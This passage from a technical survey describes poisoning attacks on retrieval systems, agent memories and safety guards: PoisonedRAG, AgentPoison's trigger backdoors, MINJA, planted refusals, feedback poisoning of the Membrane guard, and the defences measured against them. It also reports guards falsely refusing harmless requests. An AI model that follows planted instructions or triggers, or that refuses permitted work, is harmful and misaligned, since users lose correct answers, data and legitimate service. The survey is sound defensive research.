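Each PoisonedRAG text has one part that meets the retrieval condition and another that meets the generation condition. For the generation part, Zou and colleagues had a language model write a short passage that would produce the false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, if it were the only thing retrieved. They had no access to the retriever, so they used the question itself as the retrieval part. This crude method produced the 97% success rate, while the five rival attacks they tested all stayed below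 70%.

A text that contains the user's question word for word should rank high under both word matching and embeddings. Combining the two methods therefore probably won't stop this attack, even though BM25, a word-matching method, didn't rank Zhong's gibberish highly.

Later attacks need fewer texts or make each one more effective. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) optimises a text for the retriever and the language model together instead of one after the other, which raised success rates by 5% on average and up to 25%. The attack needs the internal details of both models, but texts made for one language model still fooled another up to 57% of the time. An attacker could therefore optimise a text on an open model and plant it in a system that runs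 a closed one.

### Results across collections and systems

These papers used different questions and models, so their success rates are hard to compare. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini reading the top five texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on NQ, compared with 97% in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the language model, since the original tests used PaLM 2, which Google has withdrawn. On the other four standard datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded 65–91% of the time.

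The collection mattered much more. For each dataset, the team made two expanded versions by adding texts that supported the correct answers. These are the success rates on NQ, in percent:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94 | 16 | 8 |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88 | 50 | 20 |
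| Planted text that causes a refusal | 87 | 5 | 4 |

In the original NQ collection, most questions had only one correct text in the top five. The expansions put more correct texts there, with higher similarity scores, so fewer planted texts were retrieved, and those that were retrieved competed with more correct ones. As in the child-process example, only extra entries on the same topic raise the score a planted entry must beat.

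This is probably the benchmark's most useful result for a defender, because adding good entries doesn't require detecting bad ones. But the stronger version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 44% of the time on the large expansion of another dataset, MS MARCO. The added texts also covered the same questions that were under attack, and a developer can't write several extra examples for every request somebody might target.

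Changing the language model made less difference. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted instructions 65% of the time, compared with 83–94% for the others. PoisonedRAG, which plants a false statement instead of an instruction, succeeded against it 56% of the time, only slightly less often than against the rest. A model can learn to ignore instructions in documents, but it can't recognize a false statement by its form.

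Some system designs also make attacks less effective. Attacks were less effective against chatbots that rewrite each question to reflect the earlier conversation, because the planted text matches the original wording, and against a system called FLARE, which retrieves nothing when the model doesn't need help. But more complicated designs were not safer in general. Agents that retrieve past solutions were vulnerable both to AgentPoison, an attack on their memories, and to lightly adapted document attacks.

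### Documents that cause refusals

The last row of the table is an attack on availability, which Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov called jamming. The attacker plants a text that matches a harmless question and leads the model to reply that it doesn't know or can't answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the version in the table, in which another language model writes the text. This version blocked 62% to 99% of the targeted questions on the five standard datasets, but no more than 5% on the large expansions.

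Defences can protect ordinary RAG systems fairly well against jamming. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which make the model assess its sources more carefully, cut the attack's success rate on NQ from 87% to 1% or less. They were much less effective against PoisonedRAG, which still succeeded 57–58% of the time. They probably work better against jamming because a jamming text offers no rival answer, so a model that looks for useful information can ignore the text and answer from a better source or its own knowledge.

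A safety pool lacks this advantage because many of its good entries contain refusals such as "I can't answer that," which would be useless in a document collection. A model that learned to ignore retrieved refusals would ignore the safeguard. Because these refusals are meant to influence the model, an attacker can simply attach an ordinary refusal to the wrong request, without any special wording.

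### Filters for unnatural text

Zhong's gibberish suggests a simple filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/200, the passage's perplexity is 200. Zhong and colleagues found that a closely related score separated their planted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, even when computed with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They warned that a later attack might produce more natural text.

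Li and Lupart's texts had average perplexities between 159 and 522 on the six datasets, while HotFlip's ranged from about 6,000 to 59,000. On a collection of Quora questions, a perplexity filter had trouble distinguishing Li and Lupart's texts from genuine top-ranked documents, even though a person would find the texts nonsensical.

PoisonedRAG's texts are easier still to miss, because a language model writes the misleading part in ordinary sentences. The benchmark compared the perplexity filter with two more elaborate defences. TrustRAG groups similar retrieved texts together to find suspicious ones and has a language model check the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which generates separate answers from separate passages and combines them. These are the attack success rates on NQ, in percent:

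| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 60 | 31 | 5 |
| Planted instruction | 94 | 94 | 28 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88 | 89 | 26 | 4 |
| Text that causes a refusal | 87 | 88 | 11 | 1 |

The filter, which removes surprising text, had almost no effect. It could do harm in a safety pool, because some genuine entries look strange. Safety Context Retrieval stores disguised requests, including ones hidden in code or translated into Marathi. The filter might remove those first, but it would let through a planted refusal in plain English.

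### Retrievers trained to avoid bad text

Another approach is to make the retriever itself rank harmful text lower. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, trained a single encoder to judge both relevance and safety. It ranks a document *d* for a query *q* by

S(q, d) = u(q, d) + λ · s(d)

where u is the usual relevance score, s is the estimated probability that the document is safe, and λ sets how much safety counts. The system also discards documents that look too toxic.

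The team had few labelled examples of toxic text, so they trained one model to turn harmless text into toxic text and another to detect it. They alternated between improving the two models. They also added a training penalty for large changes to the original relevance rankings, to keep the retriever useful.

When toxic documents made up 0.05% of NQ, an ordinary retriever ranked at least one in the top five for 87% of questions. ShieldRAG kept them out of the top five for every question, and it found the genuine documents as often as the ordinary retriever had before the attack. TrustRAG, which had looked strong in the benchmark, still let toxic documents through for 39% of questions, so a defence that does well against one kind of planted text may do poorly against another.

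ShieldRAG looks for abuse and other toxic content, so it isn't designed to catch a false but inoffensive statement such as "Tim Cook runs OpenAI." The two attacks in its tests came from earlier papers, so they were not built to get past its safety score.

Ranking entries by toxicity would work badly for a safety example pool. The pool deliberately contains harmful requests, each paired with the response a model should give, so a toxicity score might push down the entries needed to handle a dangerous request. A planted refusal of a harmless question would probably be scored as almost entirely non-toxic.

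Training a retriever on planted texts, rather than toxic ones, also has limits. Li and Lupart used 7,000 of their own texts as bad examples in further training, but this lowered the attack's success by only 7.9% on average. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) found that such training reduced attacks on NQ but didn't stop them. They added a filter that removes each retrieved document in turn, has the model answer again, and measures how much the answer and the model's confidence change. With this filter, no attack in their tests succeeded.

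Kumar and colleagues' filter is appealing because it needs no labelled examples of poison, but it seems open to two kinds of error. It could miss two planted texts that agree, since removing either one may barely change the answer. It could also mistake the best source for an attack when only one genuine document contains the answer, since removing that document changes the answer a great deal. A safety pool with only one good entry on a rare topic would run this second risk.

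### A vote among five passages

RobustRAG is designed to limit the effect of bad passages that get retrieved. It splits the retrieved passages into groups of one or more and has the model answer the question separately for each group, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the retriever returns *k* passages and the attacker can plant *k*′ of them. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, which leaves *k* − *k*′ genuine votes. If the top answer among those votes leads the runner-up by more than *k*′, it wins whatever the planted passages contain.

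Take five passages and the question of which mountain is the highest. The attacker wants the answer "Fuji" but would settle for any wrong answer:

| Planted passages | Votes from genuine passages | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everest 3 | 3 | Everest wins 3–2, guaranteed |
| 2 | Everest 2, no answer 1 | 2 | Tie at 2–2, no guarantee |
| 2 | Everest 2, K2 1 | 1 | Attacker backs K2, which wins 3–2 |
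| 3 | Everest 2 | 2 | Fuji wins 3–2 |

If two of the five passages are planted, the vote is safe only when all three genuine passages give the right answer, and if three are planted, it can't be safe. Xiang and colleagues say that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying only on those passages could not find the right answer.

Within those limits, the guarantee covers every possible planted text, including text written by an adaptive attacker who knows the model and the question. That is unusually strong, since most defences in this field have been shown to work only against the specific attacks tested.

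Votes are harder to count for free-form answers than for multiple choice, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. Without an attack, the system answered 71% of the news questions in RealtimeQA correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack.

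RobustRAG's experiments mostly assumed one planted passage among ten retrieved, which is reasonable for web search but optimistic elsewhere. In the benchmark, PoisonedRAG's texts filled nearly all five retrieved places, so RobustRAG's guarantee did not apply. The defense halved the attack's success rate but answered only 43% of questions correctly.

### Voting on behaviour

A safeguard could use the same rule to decide whether to refuse. In the coding assistant with four retrieved examples, the system would show the model one example at a time and count how often it refused. If one example were a planted refusal and the other three led the model to answer, the attacker's single vote could not overturn the three genuine ones, so the assistant would answer. With two planted entries, that outcome would no longer be guaranteed.

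The vote settles only whether to answer. A factual answer is often a name or a date that several passages can confirm, while a response to a difficult request may need to help with one part, decline another and add a warning. Xiang and colleagues found that keywords lose valuable information even in a paragraph-long biography. For longer texts, they add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word with each passage and, if no word is clearly ahead, use the word that the model would choose without any passages. This fallback makes sense for a biography, but in a safeguard against jailbreaks, the model would be choosing words without the examples wherever they disagree, and the jailbreak was designed to fool the model in that condition.

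Separating the examples probably also weakens them. One passage about Everest is enough to answer the question, but demonstrations seem to work partly by showing a consistent pattern. In Safety Context Retrieval, removing one of the four examples undid the protection against Skeleton Key on Qwen. Nobody has tested what happens when four copies of the model each see one example.

Irrelevant examples can also help the attacker. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, RobustRAG's model replies "I don't know", and the system doesn't count that reply. But an irrelevant demonstration gives the model no reason to abstain, so it responds as it would have without the demonstration. If the request is a jailbreak that normally works, each irrelevant example adds a vote for complying, even though the attacker didn't plant it.

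## Poisoned examples in the memories of agents

An agent's long-term memory resembles a safety example pool more closely than a document collection does, because the memory holds demonstrations. Many agents store each finished task as a request paired with the reasoning and actions used to handle it. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves a few of these pairs and uses them as examples. Unlike Han's fixed set of examples, an agent's memory keeps growing from what the agent does and reads.

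### Why agents store their successes

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents became more reliable when their examples were past runs selected for the task instead of one fixed run. Reliability rose by 20.8 points across repeated attempts at a task and by 23.2 points across variations of it. The main drawback is that each extra run added about 100,000 tokens to what the model had to process.

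Failed runs are less useful to imitate, so developers try to keep them out of an agent's memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes the typical entry as an instruction stored with a successful demonstration. The agent therefore needs a way to tell whether a run succeeded. A test environment can supply a score, but in ordinary use the agent may have only the user's feedback. Some agents store every run, whether or not it succeeded.

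A stored success is a natural target because the agent tends to repeat it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when a new request closely resembles a stored one, the new output usually resembles the stored output too. The agent is also likely to copy any errors in the stored output, and may make them worse. This extends the copying effect from the label experiments to whole tasks. If an attacker gets one bad entry past the success filter, the agent will treat it as a proven example.

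### A trigger that selects the planted examples

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) planted demonstrations that combined an ordinary request, a short trigger phrase and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. When a later request contained the trigger, the retriever returned the planted demonstrations. Without the trigger, the agent worked almost normally.

Zhong's adversarial passages had to lie close to requests that other people would write. AgentPoison instead moves the request towards the planted entries. It searches for a trigger *x* that minimises

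−D(x) + λ · S(x)

D(x) is the average distance from the embeddings of requests containing the trigger to the centres of the clusters of genuine entries. S(x) is the average distance from those requests' embeddings to their own mean, and λ sets the weight of S(x). A good trigger therefore moves any request into an empty region of embedding space and keeps all such requests close together. The planted entries contain the same trigger, so they lie in that region too. The attacker has in effect created a data void, with no genuine entries nearby to be retrieved instead. Two further conditions keep the trigger readable and make the harmful action likely.

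Chen and colleagues tested three agents. They planted 20 entries among about 23,000 driving experiences, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 experiences in a hospital-records agent's memory. The paper reports a poisoned share below 0.1%, which is correct for the first two agents, but the share for the hospital-records agent is nearly 0.3%.

The success rate of over 80% in the paper's summary also needs careful reading, because it matches how often the agent retrieved only planted demonstrations (81.2%). After such a retrieval, the agent took the attacker's intended action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests.

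Some of that harm may not come from the attack. With Llama 3 and one of the two types of retriever, the hospital agent took the action the attacker intended in only 21.5% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the harm occurred in 65.6% of all cases. This agent handled only 37.7% of requests correctly before the attack, and the results don't show how often the harm occurs without an attack.

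The attacker must be able to write to the memory, have a copy of the encoder or a similar one, and get the trigger into the victim's request. The last condition is hard to meet when the victim is a driver or a doctor, but not when attackers write their own requests, as they can with a safety example pool. Voting among the retrieved examples would not help the defender, because they are usually all planted.

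### Attacks through ordinary use

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access by using only requests that any user could send. For example, an attacker asks a hospital agent about patient A and adds a false reason for looking up patient B. The agent follows that reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, while the records already in memory keep the agent reasoning the same way. Eventually, the memory holds an ordinary question about patient A, followed by steps that fetch patient B's data. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve that record.

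Across three types of agent, 98.2% of attack requests led the agent to produce and store the record the attacker intended, and 76.8% of the victims' requests then led to the intended bad reasoning. The rate for victims' requests ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent. However, these memories were small. In most tests, the attacker sent 15 attack requests, each in several shortened versions, while other users sent 50 ordinary ones.

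MINJA also depends on all users sharing one memory. An assistant that keeps a separate memory for each person is safe from it unless the attacker takes over an account. A safety example pool normally serves everyone, so one that learns from users' requests is a shared memory of this kind.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a data-analysis agent through a document that looked like ordinary project notes but contained code. The agent ran the code, which created a memory of 100 harmless experiences and 10 bad ones. The bad entries recommended shortcuts such as skipping data checks, and were tagged as validated and safe. In 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 entries, 23 of which were bad.

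The poisoned entries made up 9% of the memory but 48% of what the agent retrieved. One reason is that the agent combined the top results of a word-matching search with those of an embedding search, so a bad entry only had to rank high in one of them. Srivastava and He also write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. Running any code found in a document is also a more serious weakness in an agent than a memory that can be poisoned.

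In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text, not code, in documents to make assistants store a false memory about the user, such as an invented preference. When the false memory concerned how the assistant should talk or what it should believe, GPT-5.5 stored it 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it 64.2% of the time. When it concerned actions with tools, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The assistants retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time in later sessions on related subjects, but at most 18% of the time in sessions on unrelated ones. Agents that had retrieved the memory for a related task acted on it in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

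| Attack | What the attacker does | What else the attack needs | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Writes entries into the memory | A trigger in the victim's request | Retrieval, action and harm |
| MINJA | Sends requests as a normal user | One memory shared by all users | Storage and bad reasoning |
| MemoryGraft | Supplies a document | An agent that runs code from documents | Retrieval |
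| False memories about the user | Supplies a document | An assistant that saves memories while reading | Storage, retrieval and behaviour |

Poisoned memories may be more dangerous when they reach an agent indirectly. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's own messages. Closing these routes involves a trade-off; *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long tasks when they store and retrieve memories eagerly, but this also gives attackers more openings.

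Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign the records of its own successful tasks and ignore unsigned ones, but they did not test this. Signing should block records that a document's code writes directly into the memory store, but not those from the MINJA attack, because there the agent carries out the task itself and would sign the bad record.

### Competition from correct memories

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital agent whose memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack succeeded 6.67% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, down from 62% with an empty memory, and 0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, down from 52.94%.

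GPT-4o-mini produced the bad record the attacker intended only 26.67% of the time, down from 100%. Llama still produced it almost every time but no longer followed it afterwards. Sunil and colleagues think Llama followed the pattern set by the correct examples rather than the planted one.

The test was easy for the defender. It used a single pair of patients and two attack requests per attempt, and the agent retrieved memories by counting differences in spelling, which favours records that mention only the right patient. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, increasing ordinary requests from 25 to 100 cut MINJA's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but the rate stayed above 80% on another set and on the shopping agent. The extra requests did not mention the victim, but Dong and colleagues suggest that they still competed for retrieval on the first set because its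 questions are short and look alike whichever patient they concern. Both results fit the document experiments, where entries that resembled the targeted request did the most to keep planted text out.

### Five memory systems compared

The most detailed current comparison is *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). Agents carried out series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and the attacker's only action was to add one malicious instruction to something a tool returned during the first task. Yang and colleagues then checked whether the memory system stored the instruction, and whether the agent retrieved it before later tasks and carried it out.

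They tested five open-source memory systems with four models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percent. Another model had rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system, except in the last column:

| System | What it stores | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Same, before rewriting |
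|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Letta | A core memory and an archive | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 7.9 |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 20.4 |

The memory systems usually stored the instruction. Graphiti stored it every time, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the instruction. Mem0 keeps only the facts that a model extracts from each session, so it never stored some instructions.

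Agents also did not always follow the instruction when it was retrieved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the instruction before every later task, but the agent carried it out in 15.1% of them. GPT-5.4-mini with Memora carried it out in 48.7%.

Rewriting mainly made agents more likely to obey what they had retrieved. For Letta with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of retrievals that led to the harmful action rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. With Graphiti, the rewritten instruction worked less often in the session where it first appeared (4.3% of the time, down from 23.1%) but slightly more often in later sessions. A developer who watched only the first session would have concluded that rewriting weakened the attack.

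The retrieval rates were high partly because the memories were nearly empty. The average series had fewer than nine tasks, and A-MEM returns five notes for each request, so there were few other notes to retrieve instead of an early one. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues mixed the four kinds of task and first filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations. With that history, Letta retrieved the instruction before 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never carried it out. Memora's agent carried it out in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of the runs. The rate per run matters more if a single unauthorised bank transfer is enough to do the harm.

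The text planted in these tests is an instruction, but it can become a demonstration. When an agent obeys the instruction, the memory system may record that session, and a later search can retrieve the record as a precedent. With the rewritten instructions and A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved at least one such record, and 13% retrieved such records but not the original entry, so deleting the original would not have helped in those tasks. A safeguard that saves its own decisions as new examples could spread a planted entry in the same way.

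### A harmless fact that brings in a poisoned episode

Memora can put a poisoned entry in the agent's prompt even if its search did not find that entry. It stores short facts and links each one to the episode it came from. After a search, it can add the linked episodes to the prompt to give the agent context.

In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, the search returned 12 facts, and links from those facts brought in 7 episodes. One of these was the poisoned episode, which the search itself had not returned. It entered the prompt because a harmless fact from the same session was relevant to the new task and linked to it. Yang and colleagues do not report how common this is.

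A planted entry normally has to outrank genuine ones, but here the poisoned episode does not. The search retrieves a harmless fact, and the episode linked to it is added to the prompt as well. A filter that checks only the search results would miss the episode, so a safety pool that links its entries to longer explanations or original conversations would need a filter that checks everything that reaches the prompt.

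### Claims that an agent can check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found that getting a false example retrieved was often easier than getting the agent to accept it. They studied agents that look for weaknesses in software using a searchable collection of 8,651 write-ups by other people. They added write-ups with a false technical claim, for example that an outside component already blocks a certain line of attack. In the successful attacks, the false write-up ranked at or near the top. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it.

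Park and colleagues explain the difference by the evidence available to the agent:

- If the files in front of the agent settle the claim, the agent nearly always rejects a false one.
- If the files do not settle it but the model's training might, the outcome depends on the model.
- If neither does, because the claim concerns how outside software behaves when it runs, every model they tested accepts it.

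They then tried false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities on Claude Opus 4.6. It rejected all three claims about old, well-documented vulnerabilities and accepted seven of the eight about vulnerabilities newer than its training. The eighth claim was about the database Redis. An earlier model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

The split between 0% and 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and colleagues assigned the categories partly by looking at which claims the agents had accepted. In some tests they also gave the false write-up directly to the agent or withheld correct ones. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which they told agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they could not. On five challenges, the acceptance rate fell from 100% to about zero. The agents could not disprove the claims, but they could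 use source code instead.

These results and those from MemoryDojo suggest that a high rank alone is not enough for an attack to succeed. Ranking still matters, because the histories that filled Letta's memory protected the agent largely by keeping the instruction out of the prompt. In a collection with few entries, the outcome depends mostly on whether the model follows the instruction.

### False facts and bad examples

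An agent with the right file can check whether a claim about a database is true. This kind of check may not catch a poisoned example of conduct, because the example may assert nothing false. "A user asked how to kill a child process, and the assistant declined" could be an accurate record, but the agent can't find out from source code whether the assistant should have declined.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, show that an attacker can poison an agent's memory with correct solutions. They sent agents unusual problems in which an odd method happened to give the right answer, and described a disaster that would follow from not using it. A check for factual errors would pass these solutions, but the agents reflected on them and stored a general rule to use the odd method, which failed on ordinary problems. For an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% in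 mathematics and from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. In tool use it fell only from 100% to 96.5%, but the agent took more than twice as many steps.

A developer could still catch a bad rule about mathematics by testing it on problems with known answers. To test a rule about when to refuse, somebody first has to decide which requests warrant refusal. A written policy can settle some of these cases.

Examples of conduct can also be compared with one another. One proposed defence, A-MemGuard, looks for memories that lead to different reasoning from their neighbours. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this does not work for memories of bare facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. In this respect, examples of conduct are easier to check than facts, if most of their neighbours are genuine.

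Safety training gives a model another standard for judging examples, but it guards against some planted examples better than others, as Class-RAG's reversed-label test suggested. An example of harmful compliance conflicts with what the model has learned, much as the claim about Redis did, while a planted refusal does not.

A security memory can acquire a bad rule from a real attack. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker exposes such a memory to a harmful series of actions, and the defence writes its own rule in response. The rule can keep blocking the original attack while also causing a lasting loss of legitimate service.

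## Membrane, a safety memory tested against poisoning

A defence that learns only from attacks tends to block harmless requests that resemble them. Choi and colleagues designed Membrane to avoid this. Each entry in its memory, called a cell, pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. The researchers also planted hostile entries in the memory and measured the damage. The papers on SCR, RAG-Pref and Class-RAG include no such test.

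Membrane is a guard, a separate model that checks each request before the chat model or agent acts on it. In the main tests, every model in the system was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

### What a cell contains

One of the paper's examples starts with a request for the best places in South Africa to sell elephant ivory without getting caught. An automated attack reworded it as a question from a researcher who wanted to help stop poaching, and the guard let it through. Membrane then wrote a cell titled "Persuasion: S2 Non-Violent Crimes". Under this cell, the guard should block persuasively worded requests for practical details of illegal activity, and allow requests for places where people can legally watch and photograph elephants.

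The cell's title names the trick and a broad type of harm but doesn't mention ivory, so the cell can also match a persuasive request about a different crime. The harmless half is weaker, because a safari question is easy to tell apart from the original request. A real researcher who asked how ivory traffickers work would match the blocking condition and might well get a refusal.

### From request to decision

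1. The retriever scores every cell by its similarity to the request multiplied by the cell's weight, which is normally 1.0. It keeps the best 15.
2. A language model called the Retrieval Critic labels each of the 15 "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". Its instructions are to compare the trick and the help requested, and to ignore shared names or places. Up to five cells with the first two labels go on to the guard.
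3. The guard reads the request, a written policy and those cells, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Some cells for agents also contain a "safe veto", a narrow description of the harmless version. If the request closely matches it, the guard should answer "safe" even when other details look dangerous.

A planted cell can reach the guard even after the critic rejects it. If the critic labels no cell "applies", the guard still gets the five highest-scoring cells with the critic's labels attached, and if the critic rejects every cell, the guard gets the top two. This avoids discarding useful cells by mistake. The critic also slows down chat requests, which took 12.9 seconds each with the full system and 2.3 seconds without the critic.

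### What the harmless half adds

Choi and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. They tested each version on harmful requests to a chat model (HarmBench) and harmful tasks for an agent (AgentHarm), both plain and disguised by six kinds of attack. These are the average rates, in percent:

| Version | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
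|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without a memory | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past requests stored with their verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Cells with blocking conditions only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Cells with space for both kinds of condition | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Same, written from pairs of requests | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Same, with the critic | 11.2 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

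The setup in the second row is the closest to an ordinary safety example pool, and it stopped few attacks. General blocking conditions stopped far more but raised false refusals on HarmBench from 1.9% to 13.7%. Giving the writer a harmless counterpart for each harmful request lowered that rate to 3.7%.

The low rates on HarmBench apply to ordinary requests, since human raters scored the harmless ones at an average of only 1.23 out of 5 for how harmful they looked. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that other researchers wrote to look harmful, Membrane reduced false refusals from 56.9% to 33.5%, which is still a third of the requests. Membrane also refused harmless agent tasks, 7–14% of them when it ran on Qwen3-8B and 35–48% when it ran on the larger Qwen3-32B.

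### Learning from live requests

Membrane can keep learning while in use. After a request, it receives a verdict that the guard let an attack through, refused something harmless, or was right. One model then decides whether to create a cell, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or do nothing. Another model writes the text of any new or updated cell. Ordinary code checks the format and sets the weight, so the writing model cannot give its own cell a higher rank. The memory holds at most 200 cells and rejects a new one whose similarity to an existing cell exceeds 0.85, which should stop an attacker from filling it with near-copies.

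To measure the gain, Choi and colleagues exposed the system to attacks it had not seen before. They scored it by F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines the attack success rate (ASR) and the false refusal rate (FRR):

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

A guard scores zero if it blocks everything or blocks nothing. Membrane averaged 84.8 with its memory frozen and 90.9 with learning switched on. The gain ranged from 0.4 points against PAIR to 13.4 against PAP, the kind of persuasive rewording used in the ivory example.

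While learning, Membrane refused 3.6–5.4% of harmless requests, compared with 17.5–20.4% for a Qwen3-8B guard retrained on examples of the other attacks. But the retrained guard let through only 0.9% of attacks, compared with 12.7% for Membrane, so a developer who cares mainly about stopping attacks might prefer retraining.

The test made learning easier than it would be in a real service, because the system always received the correct verdict and a suitable harmless counterpart. A real service has to get its verdicts from user reports, staff or another model. User reports give users a way to write to the memory, and developers can't simply remove it because they need the reports to learn about new attacks. Someone who files a report chooses the request and can lie about whether it was harmful. A false complaint about an unfair refusal might cause the system to delete a good cell.

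### Poison sent as feedback

The first poisoning test used this route. Choi and colleagues built a clean memory from 80 interactions, then let an attacker control some of the feedback. In one version the attacker passed off harmless requests as harmful, to cause refusals. In the other, the attacker passed off harmful requests as harmless, to get them answered. The team suppressed the normal guard mechanism during the attack to make the test harder for the memory. All figures are percentages:

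| Poison | Share of poison | Attack success | False refusals | Poison retrieved | Retrieved poison removed by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10.8 | – | – |
| Harmless marked harmful | 10 | – | 10.8 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmless marked harmful | 20 | – | 15.4 | 7.5 | 35.7 |
| None | 0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Harmful marked harmless | 10 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 38.9 |
| Harmful marked harmless | 20 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 40.0 |

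With 20% poison, attack success rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. These rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests. If the test was that size, one more attack succeeded and 11 more requests were falsely refused, so chance could explain the first increase and part of the second.

By contrast, a small share of poisoned reports was enough to corrupt the retrained classifier that Huang and colleagues attacked.

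### Why attack success barely moved

Choi and colleagues say Membrane resisted poisoning because the retriever seldom returned the poisoned cells and the critic removed 33–40% of those that were retrieved. The critic's contribution was modest because it checks whether a cell is relevant, and a false cell about the right kind of request can pass that check.

These reasons explain why both attacks had limited effects, but not why false refusals rose more than attack success. One likely cause is the guard's safety training, which probably also limited the effect of Class-RAG's reversed labels. Another may be the format of the cells. The writing model must include blocking conditions in every cell and write nothing about a purely harmless request. There shouldn't be any cells that only allow requests, so an attacker who wants compliance has to use the exceptions. This would also explain the last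 row of the table, where an attack meant to get harmful requests answered nearly doubled false refusals.

The safe veto looks like the weak point because it can override other signs of danger. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows both the guard's prompt and the memory's contents. They acknowledge that such an attacker could directly target the harmless half of a cell. The poisoning test also used only one small guard model and only chat requests.

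### The same pattern in an agent's defence

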